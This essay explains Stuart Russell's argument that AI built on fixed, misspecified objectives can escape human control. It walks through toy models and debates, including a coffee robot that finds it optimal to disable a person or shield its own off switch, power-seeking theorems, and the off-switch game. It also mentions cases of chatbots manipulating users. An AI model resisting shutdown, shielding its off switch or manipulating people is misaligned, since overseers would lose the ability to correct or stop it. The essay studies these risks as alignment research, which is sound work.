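# Stuart Russell's argument that misspecified objectives lead to loss of control

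## The argument of "Human Compatible" and its analogies

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,300 universities use. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that if people keep building AI in the usual way, which his textbook had taught, they will lose control of machines once the machines become capable enough.

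Russell's argument is about the objectives people give machines. An objective is whatever a machine chooses its actions to achieve, or whatever its developers train it to achieve, and engineers often write it as a number to maximize or minimize. A navigation app, for example, searches the possible routes to the driver's destination and returns the one that minimizes some quantity, usually travel time. People supply a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it, an arrangement Russell calls the standard model. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces this model back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. He also finds it well beyond AI, since control theorists minimize a cost function, statisticians minimize an expected loss, and economists maximize utility.

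Suppose a navigation app finds a shortcut past a school that saves each driver four seconds. The app will send everybody that way because its objective counts travel time but not noise or children crossing the road. Such an objective is misspecified, meaning that it leaves out or misstates something people care about. Little harm results in this case because residents complain and the company changes the app. Loss of control means that people no longer have that remedy and cannot correct, stop or replace an AI system that acts against their interests.

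The first edition of the textbook, in 1995, closed with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", which pointed to good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 Russell had decided that the question in that title was possibly the most important one facing humanity.

### From a fixed objective to loss of control

The argument has five steps:

1. Developers build AI systems to achieve objectives that people supply.
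2. People cannot state everything they care about, completely and correctly, in such an objective.
3. A more capable machine achieves the stated objective more fully, partly at the expense of whatever the objective leaves out.
4. A capable enough machine also has a reason to resist correction, because it will not achieve its present objective if somebody switches it off or changes that objective.
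5. Greater capability therefore makes the same error more harmful and harder to undo.

The claim that developers supply objectives is an empirical one about engineering practice, so it can go out of date. It fitted route finders and game-playing programs well in 2019, but it fits less well for language models, which begin by learning to predict human text.

The claim that people cannot state their objectives in full is also empirical, and Russell supports it with examples. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he said that lists of what human beings value never mention the colour of the sky, because nobody is thinking of changing it, but that a lot of people would be really upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. An objective with a thousand terms might still lack a million others that never occurred to the people who wrote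 it. Even a complete list would not be enough, because people would also have to give every goal, exception and caveat the right weight, as Quanta Magazine (2020) noted in its summary of the argument.

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) explains why an omission from the objective can do more than a little damage. If the outcome depends on *n* variables and the objective on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, a system that optimizes the objective will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. Leaving noise out of the navigation app's objective gives noise no weight, so the app will accept any amount of it to save one second. But a variable can stay where it is if moving it gains the machine nothing. Harm requires a conflict between what the objective contains and what it omits, and a machine able to act on that conflict. More capable machines find more such conflicts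 and are better able to act on them.

Russell infers that a machine with a fixed objective would resist correction, without assuming that it has a survival instinct. The machine compares possible futures and prefers actions that avoid being switched off, because its objective would then go unachieved. Staying switched on becomes an instrumental goal, one the machine pursues because it helps to reach another. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from the book, puts it this way: "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead." His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* adds that a capable machine would also try to secure money, computing power and physical resources, since these help with almost any task. The argument assumes that the machine can foresee being switched off and has some means of preventing it.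 A navigation app can do neither, and whether other systems can has to be determined by observation.

If these claims hold, they change which mistakes people can recover from. While machines are stupid, Russell said in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), people who supply a wrong objective can reset the machine, fix the objective and try again. With a machine more intelligent than its makers, a wrong objective sets up something like a chess match between humanity and the machine, which humanity would lose. The chess comparison hides a gap in the argument, because a machine can have a reason to resist without being able to resist successfully. Step 5 needs a machine that can outplay the people and institutions around it.

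The argument does not require a conscious machine. In a 2022 essay, Russell quotes Alan Turing, who told a Manchester audience in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell interprets the remark as a forecast about machines with fixed objectives that people have given them. On that reading, a highly competent machine and an imperfect statement of human preferences are enough for people to lose control.

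### Gorillas and King Midas

Much of the argument's public influence comes from two comparisons, one of which is with gorillas. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow them. Russell's gorilla problem, in a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains substantially more intelligent machines.

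The gorilla case shows that superior intelligence can bring power over others. Gorillas are much stronger than people, and those who clear a forest generally do so because they want the land, not out of hatred. Russell defines power in the 2022 essay as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. But the case does not explain why the objectives of the two parties would conflict in the first place. Gorillas did not design human beings and had no chance to choose what human beings would want. Russell concedes a version of this point in his book. After comparing the arrival of superintelligent AI with that of a superior alien civilization, he adds that people have some say over AI but not over aliens.

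The story of King Midas supplies the missing conflict. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did, including his food, his drink and his family. In 2014 Russell summarized the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The god who grants the wish bears Midas no ill will and understands his request, which is clear but incomplete. Russell calls this the King Midas problem. It illustrates the claims about omission but not resistance to correction, because in Ovid's telling Bacchus takes pity on Midas and lets him wash the gift away in a river. Russell often says that people who get three wishes from a genie always use the third to undo the first two, and he worries that with machines there may be no third wish. An earlier Future of Life Institute article on the Midas problem quotes a description of the risk as the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility"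 of deploying an optimizer more intelligent than the people who set its objective.

The gorilla case involves power but no faulty wish, while the Midas story involves a faulty wish but no struggle for power. Together they describe a coherent scenario, which is enough to answer the claim that such a loss of control is impossible. But a single episode of evolution and a myth are not a basis for estimating how often capable machines with incomplete objectives will escape correction.

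### Pinker on intelligence and dominance

Pinker's first objection in the Future of Life Institute conversation applies directly to the gorilla analogy. He argued that the fear of machines doing to us what we did to the dodo confuses intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans have both, he said, because we evolved by natural selection, which favors those who capture scarce resources and win mates. An artifact has no such history. Its designers give it a goal, and he saw no reason for that goal to be domination. He added that complex systems do not, in general, work to perpetuate themselves. His iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee that stings an intruder dies for the sake of the colony.

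Pinker's objection is a fair criticism of the gorilla comparison. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on what natural selection can teach about AI, says that evolution is ruthlessly competitive and tends to produce selfishness and a hunger for power, and that optimists, like Pinker, think the analogy with AI fails on this point. The objection would refute Russell's argument if that argument depended on machines inheriting the human desire for status, but it does not.

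Russell replied that the argument does not assume that AI has a will to dominate, and that he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who thought it depended on this. He pointed to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that a powerful optimizer with any finite list of goals will try to gain computing power and other resources, because these help it achieve whatever goals it has.

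Pinker's examples fit this reply rather well, because under the instrumental argument a system protects itself only where survival serves its objective. The bee dies because its behaviour serves the colony, and a machine whose objective required its own destruction would likewise destroy itself. The iPhone does not choose actions by predicting their consequences. Neither example applies to a system that plans and must keep running to complete its task.

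Later in the conversation, Pinker made a better version of his point, that people could build tools that solve specific problems and decline to build general planners. Russell had already answered this in a 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute. He recalled that Yann LeCun set out to build a narrow tool for reading words and figures on bank cheques, and developed the convolutional network, a very general technique later used to recognize objects and speech. Many useful tools are also already planners on a small scale. A Go program perceives a board and chooses moves, and a household robot would have to perceive a house and choose actions in it. These examples make it doubtful that a policy of building only tools would last long, but they do not show that every tool becomes a planner with an incentive to avoid being switched off.

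Pinker also doubts that "superintelligence" means anything, since there is no single scale of intelligence running from squirrel to human and onward. Russell grants this. Chimpanzees, for example, are probably better than humans at remembering strings of digits, but this has helped them very little.

### Would an intelligent machine pursue one goal?

Pinker's other objection is to the Midas analogy. He said the stories people tell about AI all involve a system with one crude goal, such as a paperclip maker that turns human bodies into paperclips, or a machine that cures cancer by giving everyone tumours to experiment on. He argued that no engineer works like this. A car is built to go from A to B, but it also has brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He called a system that pursued a single goal regardless of everything else "self-evidently unintelligent".

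Russell called the question of whether a machine has one goal or many "a complete red herring". Engineers routinely combine goals, as Uber's routing software does. But in the standard model, a machine with many goals still needs a single ranking of futures to choose between them. It might weight each goal and add up the results. The sum would then include terms for the brakes and the muffler, but anything the designers did not think of would still have a weight of zero. Russell agreed that adding terms reduces the risk, but it is difficult to know when the list is complete.

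For most of a century, people designed cars for speed, comfort and range, and left exhaust fumes out of the specification. They eventually noticed the omission and fixed it, though American cars did not generally carry catalytic converters until the mid-1970s. This history supports Russell's point that people easily leave things out, and also Pinker's that they reliably fix them afterwards. The decisive question is whether people could still make the repair if a machine had a reason to prevent it, and the example can't settle that because no car ever had such a reason.

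Russell's second reply was that Pinker had built good behaviour into the meaning of "intelligent". Defining an intelligent system as one that behaves as we would wish removes the problem, but does not explain how to build such a system. It also fits poorly with Pinker's own argument against the fear that AI would seek dominance. There he relied on David Hume's distinction between what one wants and how well one can get it to argue that intelligence does not automatically bring a desire for power. Philosophers of AI call this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By the same reasoning, intelligence does not automatically bring a concern for side effects.

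The same confusion appears in an objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which Russell took up in 2019. Brooks thought it impossible for a program to be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals and yet not understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answered that the program may understand perfectly well, because a machine can understand what people want without being built to pursue it. A swindler usually has an excellent grasp of what the victim wants. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it start refusing addresses divisible by 17. Similarly, a language model's skill at describing human values does not by itself establish what its training has led it to pursue. Understanding does help in one respect, because a machine that grasps what people mean can act on it if its makers find a way to have it do so.

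The part of Pinker's objection that survives is his claim that nobody would give a system control of the planet's infrastructure without first testing "the living daylights" out of it. LeCun makes a related claim, that designers would build in safeguards. Russell answered with the example of the Pentium chip, which Intel tested on billions of arithmetic examples and still shipped with a fault. He remembered the fault as one in multiplication when it was in division, but this doesn't affect his argument. Testers can compare a chip's answers with known correct ones, but to test a powerful AI system they would have to foresee all the ways it might use the world to reach its objective. Pinker replied that if the world is too complex for the testers to foresee all this, it is too complex for the machine as well, so no machine will have the near-miraculous powers of the stories. He is right that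 no machine will have such powers, and Russell agreed that some fears in the field are physically absurd. But the argument requires only that the machine do better than the people overseeing it, which doesn't require foreseeing everything, just as AlphaGo doesn't foresee every game.

Russell then offered what he called an existence proof, borrowed from the computer scientist Danny Hillis. He described the fossil fuel industry as an algorithm that maximizes a badly designed objective, such as discounted quarterly profit. People pointed out the danger a hundred years ago and everybody now knows the objective is wrong, he said, yet the industry has outwitted the rest of the human race. Pinker preferred a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the external damage. An externality is a cost that the decision-maker's objective omits, so Pinker's explanation describes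 the same mechanism in economic terms. The example is good evidence that large organizations can pursue an incomplete objective for decades despite known objections. It is weaker evidence about machines, because the industry consists of people, has millions of willing customers, and can still be regulated.

### The cost of worrying

Pinker's remaining objection, which would apply even if the argument were sound in principle, is that worry can itself do harm. He argues that vivid accidents stoked an irrational fear of nuclear power, which kept many countries from adopting it as France did, and they burned fossil fuels instead. Fear of genetically modified crops, he says, held back a technology that could have improved nutrition and saved water and pesticide. He thinks clever people who spend their time on AI catastrophe are using up a "worry budget" that would be better spent on climate change,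 pandemics and nuclear war. He also objects that multiplying a tiny probability by the infinite harm of extinction would justify funding work on any imagined threat, and gives the evolution of toxic killer gerbils as an example.

Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding toxic killer gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether this was a good idea. He also drew the opposite lesson from the history of nuclear power. He argued that the world lost the benefits because the industry paid too little attention to the risks, had its accident at Chernobyl, and never recovered. In the 2019 article, he writes that net new nuclear capacity per year between 1991 and 2010 was about a tenth of what it had been just before the accident. For him, a culture of safety consists of people pointing out failure modes, and he counts his own argument as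 an example.

Both readings of Chernobyl can be true. The accident was avoidable, and the public reaction to it may well have killed more people than the accident did. The case therefore supports paying early, specific attention to how a design can fail, and taking some care over how frightening one makes the danger sound. It does not establish how much of our worry should go to AI, because that depends on a probability that Russell's argument does not provide.

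Russell's forecasts have changed. In 2020 he told Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, and he expected people to respond by working out how to make the technology provably safe or by placing very strong restrictions on its development. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported that by February 2026 he was warning that the companies' race could risk human extinction. The two statements are compatible, because his optimism in 2020 depended on how people would behave. His logical argument was the same in both years, so it cannot explain the change in his forecast.

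### Russell on the word "alignment"

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the model had got worse on deception and on seeking authorization. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in an October interview with The Information, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. He also discussed the term "alignment", the field's usual name for getting AI systems to act in accordance with human goals. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said that he first used the term in 2014 and now regrets it.

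He objects that the word "alignment" suggests the wrong solution. People hear it and conclude that the only solution is a machine that agrees with them perfectly, knows exactly what they want and helps them get it, which he considers unattainable. They also assume that developers align a system once and can then leave it to run by itself.

This restates the second step of Russell's 2019 argument, though it looks like a retreat and some headlines presented it as one. If developers could align a machine perfectly in advance, they could write down a complete and correct objective, and the standard model would be safe. InternetUA reports that Russell made the case with his old examples. A robot that can only roll around a laboratory may safely take commands such as going to the lift or greeting a visitor, because its makers can foresee most of what might follow. If a system has a far wider range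 of actions in the real world, its makers are in the position of Midas. Instead of perfect agreement, Russell wants a machine that stays uncertain about human preferences and therefore leaves people room to correct it.

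## Mathematical models and the dispute with Yann LeCun

The fourth step of Russell's argument is that a capable machine has a reason to resist correction. Because this is a claim about what follows from a fixed objective, a small mathematical model can test it. Russell offered one in September 2019, in the comments under a Facebook post by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just argued in *Scientific American*, much as Pinker did later, that fear of an AI takeover confuses intelligence with a drive for dominance. Several other researchers joined the thread, which is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

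### The coffee robot

Russell's model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses actions, each action leads to a new state with some probability, and states have rewards. The agent here is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off along the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of interruption is 0.05, a robot that leaves the person alone has an expected reward of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. A robot that disables the person first has an expected reward of 1. The optimal robot therefore disables the person, and it would do so even if the chance of interruption were one in a million, because pressing the button does not reduce its reward. Russell stressed that the model contains "no built-in survival instinct, nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

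Pinker's examples of the phone and the bee do not refute this result, because the robot plans and has to keep running to finish its task. LeCun's first reply, that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, is correct but applies only to tasks that end. A robot told to keep an office supplied with coffee would never be finished.

### Safeguards, retaliation and a shielded switch

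LeCun's main reply was that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will cause deaths, which is true but no reason to expect anyone to build such cars. Zador added that a robot that attacks people risks retaliation.

Both replies work inside the model. A penalty for harming a person makes the attack a bad choice if it exceeds 0.05, the amount the robot gains by attacking. Retaliation has the same effect if the chance that it stops the delivery exceeds 0.05. Now suppose the robot can also shield its off switch so that nobody can reach it, without losing any reward.

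| Robot's action | No safeguard | Penalty of 0.2 for harm | 10% chance that retaliation stops the delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disable the person | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Shield the off switch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot that shields its off switch harms nobody, so it avoids the penalty, but it still ends human control. Zador had suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its switch, so it would not need to kill anyone. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

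Designers could penalize shielding too, but the robot might then take a route where nobody sees it, or report that all is well when it is not, and each of these would need its own penalty. The penalties would also have to be the right size. If the task is worth 100 instead of 1, avoiding a 5% chance of interruption gains the robot 5, and a penalty of 0.2 no longer deters it. A very large penalty can stop the robot from doing the task at all. With a penalty of 1,000 for harm and a 1-in-500 chance of scalding somebody, carrying the coffee has an expected penalty of 2. If the task is worth only 1, the robot stays in the kitchen.

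A neater patch is to compensate the robot for shutdown. If it also receives 1 when somebody switches it off, leaving the person alone yields 0.95 + 0.05 = 1, which only ties with interfering. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that the parts of a shutdown button might be slightly useful for something else, and even a trivial benefit would make the robot prefer to avoid the button. If designers raise the compensation above 1, the robot does better by getting itself switched off.

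### Can people keep changing the objective?

LeCun did not expect designers to foresee everything. He said that societies have corrected misaligned objectives for millennia, through education for children and laws for companies, and that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can modify their objectives directly. He gave the example of Facebook, which he said had stopped maximizing clicks several years before the debate and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before it.

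Russell said that this confirmed his point. Facebook's platform was not especially intelligent, but it reached billions of people for hours a day, and competent engineers had still given it the wrong objective. The episode counts against LeCun's claim that only fools would do this, though how the platform's objectives affected its users is a separate, empirical question. The episode also supports LeCun's claim that companies can replace a bad objective, since Facebook did so and its software could not resist the change.

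Near the end, LeCun said he thought both sides accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building powerful systems with objectives that are "(somehow) un-modifiable". Russell's argument gives a mechanism for how that could happen in its fourth step, which applies to changes of objective as well as to shutdown. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Russell asked why an agent would enter a process that would change its objectives and so make it fail at its current ones.

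LeCun also proposed building a second machine solely to neutralize dangerous ones. He said that it would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones. He gave no evidence that this is always true. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated much of the debate, interpreted Russell's worry as being that such guardians would carry weapons and could have misaligned objectives themselves. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over AI systems. In the model, a guardian is another source of retaliation. A guardian helps if it recognizes shielding and deception as well as violence, and if people can still switch it off.

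LeCun also objected that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained a system on an objective in advance, and the finished system then did its task without regard to that objective. AI agents have since made the remark about autonomy outdated, but training a system on an objective still differs from building one that plans to achieve it. LeCun has since advocated a design of the second kind, which he calls objective-driven AI. Such a machine plans actions that complete its task and satisfy built-in guardrails. The coffee robot is a closer model of that machine than of a chatbot, and the machine's safety then depends on whether the guardrails cover the equivalent of shielding the switch.

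When LeCun said that existential threats have to be explicitly designed, Russell answered with the fossil-fuel example he later used against Pinker, pointing out that nobody created the corporation to endanger humanity. He added that governments can measure pollution and tax it, which is the usual legal remedy, but that it is very hard to put a price on a system that manipulates what people want or believe.

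Bengio concluded that the dispute was about whether people can handle the gap between a machine's objective and human values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk. This is a fair reading of their temperaments, but nobody in the Facebook debate had derived the 99.9% figure.

### How general is the result?

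Zador also objected that killing everyone would be the best strategy in almost none of the possible scenarios. Russell's example proves that a reason to resist can exist, which is all he claimed, but it doesn't show how common such reasons are. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) approached that question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by counting objectives.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the reward an agent can expect from there onwards if it acts optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose every state has a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever and can expect a reward of 1/2 per step. An agent that can still choose which of two states to settle in can expect the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3.

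The main argument works by shuffling rewards. Suppose a robot can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is "off", and each state has a different reward. Across all the ways of shuffling these rewards, "off" has the highest in a quarter of cases, and the optimal robot stays on in the rest. With a thousand states, it stays on in 999 cases out of 1,000. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour keeping the player alive even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

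The theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. They also require a symmetry, roughly that the options left open by one choice include a copy of the options left open by the other. "Most" gives equal weight to every shuffle of the rewards, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not yet say when power-seeking in their sense takes power away from anyone else, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

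The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this counting in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He observes that most shufflings of a decent person's values would favour mugging, insulting or murdering an old lady over helping her, which is no evidence of what a decent person will do. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same arithmetic, most objectives would then favour Dreamland. Either real agents would go there, which gives engineers an easy way to contain them, or they would see that Dreamland is another way of being off, in which case the number of states was not a good guide to their behaviour. This is a strong objection to reading the theorem as a forecast, because the count depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

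Thorstad also objects that an argument for catastrophe has to show that machines would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and avoiding shutdown is well short of that. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices this makes more likely. He finds that in any single decision between two acts, neither becomes more likely. He does find some bias towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, and keep more choices open later, but none towards survival or gathering resources as such. An agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon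 as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources.

Gallow and Turner reach different results partly because they allow the agent different kinds of preferences. Gallow's agent can have preferences about how an outcome comes about, so an agent with random preferences is as likely to dislike disabling a person as to like it. In Russell's example, the coffee robot's only objective is that the coffee arrives. This seems closer to engineering practice, since designers who reward a result often don't specify the means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the idea of power as a convergent goal contains "at least an element of truth" but may be of limited use for prediction.

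Russell imagines a machine that gives everybody tumours in order to cure cancer quickly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes giving GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asking whether it would give everybody tumours to do so. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange is good evidence that a careless instruction to a language model is not the same as a fixed objective in Russell's sense, because the model's training has already shaped how it responds to instructions. However, it is poor evidence about Russell's imagined machine, which really does optimize the speed of a cure.

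Russell's argument depends on how often the incomplete objectives that people actually write are dangerous, not on whether most conceivable objectives are. Neither the theorems nor their critics measure that frequency.

### The three principles and the off-switch game

Russell's alternative in *Human Compatible* rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. An assistance game is a mathematical model of this, in which a person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on.

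Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, used a very small game of this kind to study shutdown. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it or to switch the robot off. Say the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Then:

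- acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2;
- switching itself off yields 0;
- deferring to a person who never errs yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The robot leaves its off switch alone because the person's decision is evidence of what the person wants. If the person allowed the action 60% of the time regardless of its value, deferring would yield 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 expected from acting. The coffee robot treats people as this kind of random hazard.

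People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*. This falls below 2 once *e* exceeds 0.4, and the robot then does better by ignoring the person. The threshold equals the probability the robot assigns to the action being harmful. A robot that is 99% sure an action is good should defer only to a person who errs less than 1% of the time, and a robot that is completely sure has no reason to defer.

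Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. A machine also has less reason to accept correction as it learns about human preferences and becomes more certain of them. Designers can't keep the machine as unsure as possible, since it would then be of little use. The model also assumes that the robot can learn only from the switch. With another source of information, the researchers note, it might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. The original analysis of human error also assumed particular mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed those assumptions and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

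### When the machine is uncertain about the wrong things

Ryan Carey's criticism is more damaging. In his game, one action is worth 2 to the person in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while an alternative is always worth 1. The robot doesn't know which case it is in, but the person can tell it. One time in ten, however, a programming error flips a sign, so the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50. It then prefers the first action in both cases, whatever the person tells it. As a result, the person loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the 2 they could gain at best.

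Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. A hard-coded shutdown command restores the person's expected reward to 0.9, but only until the robot finds a way to bypass it. Carey concludes that because an off switch is meant for cases where everything else has failed, it should depend on one small, verified component rather than on the designers having got all the machine's beliefs right.

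Russell's second principle thus only partly solves the problem he describes. People no longer have to write down their preferences, but they still have to give the machine a set of possible preferences that includes the true ones, and a sound model of how human behaviour reveals them. They can still leave out something that matters, though a range of possibilities is easier to get right than a single answer.

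A machine with a faultless model may still be unable to tell two goals apart. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a paper from July 2026, proves that if the best action for one goal is also a best action for another, seeing a person take it can't make the machine certain of the true goal. Somebody filling a kettle, for instance, may want tea or coffee. As a remedy, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* explores having people choose actions that teach the machine their goal, and having the machine interpret those actions as teaching.

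### An assistance game in Minecraft

For years, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell, used the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible goals. The group started with AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, and added a network that predicts both the plan and the person's next moves.

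An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method had failed at this task. Most of its early guesses were wrong and earned negative rewards, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly, but they warned that such an assistant might have an incentive to prevent the person from building, much as Russell's coffee robot has an incentive to prevent people from switching it off.

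AssistanceZero did much better. With a simulated human partner, it built about 26% of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant broke one misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed the other misplaced blocks by itself.

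This is progress toward showing that assistance games are practical, which many researchers had doubted. It does not yet test whether people can keep control of the assistant, because the game has no off switch and the assistant starts with the correct assumption that the goal is some arrangement of ten kinds of block. Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models to future work. In the version they sketch, one language model would simulate the user and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task, so the assistant would serve real users only as well as those two models represented them.

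## What has been observed in real AI systems

### Recommendation systems

Russell's main example of a wrong objective already in use is the recommendation system, the software that chooses which posts or videos a social media user sees next. Companies usually train it to maximize clicks or other engagement. Russell argues that engagement is a poor measure of what users want, and that a system maximizing it learns to change its users.

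In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested the claim about engagement on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The algorithm's choices also left users feeling slightly worse about their political opponents, by 0.17.

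Users liked the algorithm's selection of tweets slightly better overall than the chronological one, by 0.06, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm keeps people on the platform longer. So for political content, what keeps users engaged differs slightly from what they say they want. Russell's research center at Berkeley funded the study, but the researchers registered their five hypotheses in advance and reported that one failed.

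The researchers also tried a different objective, ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This objective also left something out. It reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side, and hostility toward that side stayed about the same.

In his 2023 *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, Russell claimed that recommendation systems manipulate users over long periods to make them "more predictable in their content consumption decisions". He relied on theory and simulations, and added that common sense suggests people with extreme views are easier to predict. He said that secrecy at the companies that run these systems had prevented large-scale experiments on the question.

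In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, published that same year, Guess and colleagues ran a field experiment comparing ranked with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Milli and colleagues report that the experiment found no significant effect on hostility between political camps, measured between two weeks and three months after the start. This is evidence against ranking polarizing users quickly, but it could still do so slowly, or indirectly by changing what other people choose to post.

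Neither study measured whether users became more predictable. The proposed mechanism also has a gap. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a particular tweet, and a system that scores one tweet at a time gives no weight to changing what the user will like next year. However, companies choose between versions of an algorithm by testing which one retains users, and this could favour versions that change people without any system planning it. Evidence from real users so far modestly supports the claim about engagement, but the claim about manipulation still rests on theory.

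### Where a language model's goals come from

A recommendation system fits the standard model well, since people choose a metric and the software maximizes it. Language models fit less well, partly because predicting human text is only the first stage of their training. Developers next train them to imitate sample conversations, and then to produce answers that human raters or automated graders score highly. Each stage has an objective, but the finished model does not necessarily pursue any of them.

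Russell told the Senate that the first stage of training, which he described as imitation learning, might give a system goals nobody specified. In this stage, the system learns to reproduce the behaviour of others. People choose their words to persuade a reader, win an office or find a spouse, so a system that imitates them may learn to pursue similar goals whenever a conversation prompts them. His example was Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which urged a *New York Times* journalist for pages to leave his wife. Such goals need not be consistent, and the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

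Russell presented this as a possibility, and the Sydney conversation can't establish more than that. A model continuing a love story would write nearly the same lines as a model trying to win someone over. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether the model changes its methods when one fails.

By November 2026 Russell was more definite. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reports a talk in Delhi in which he said that a survival instinct would give AI systems facing a general threat a reason to act pre-emptively against people. His 2019 example of a robot told to fetch coffee did not depend on such an instinct, since the robot would resist being switched off only because that would stop it from fetching the coffee.

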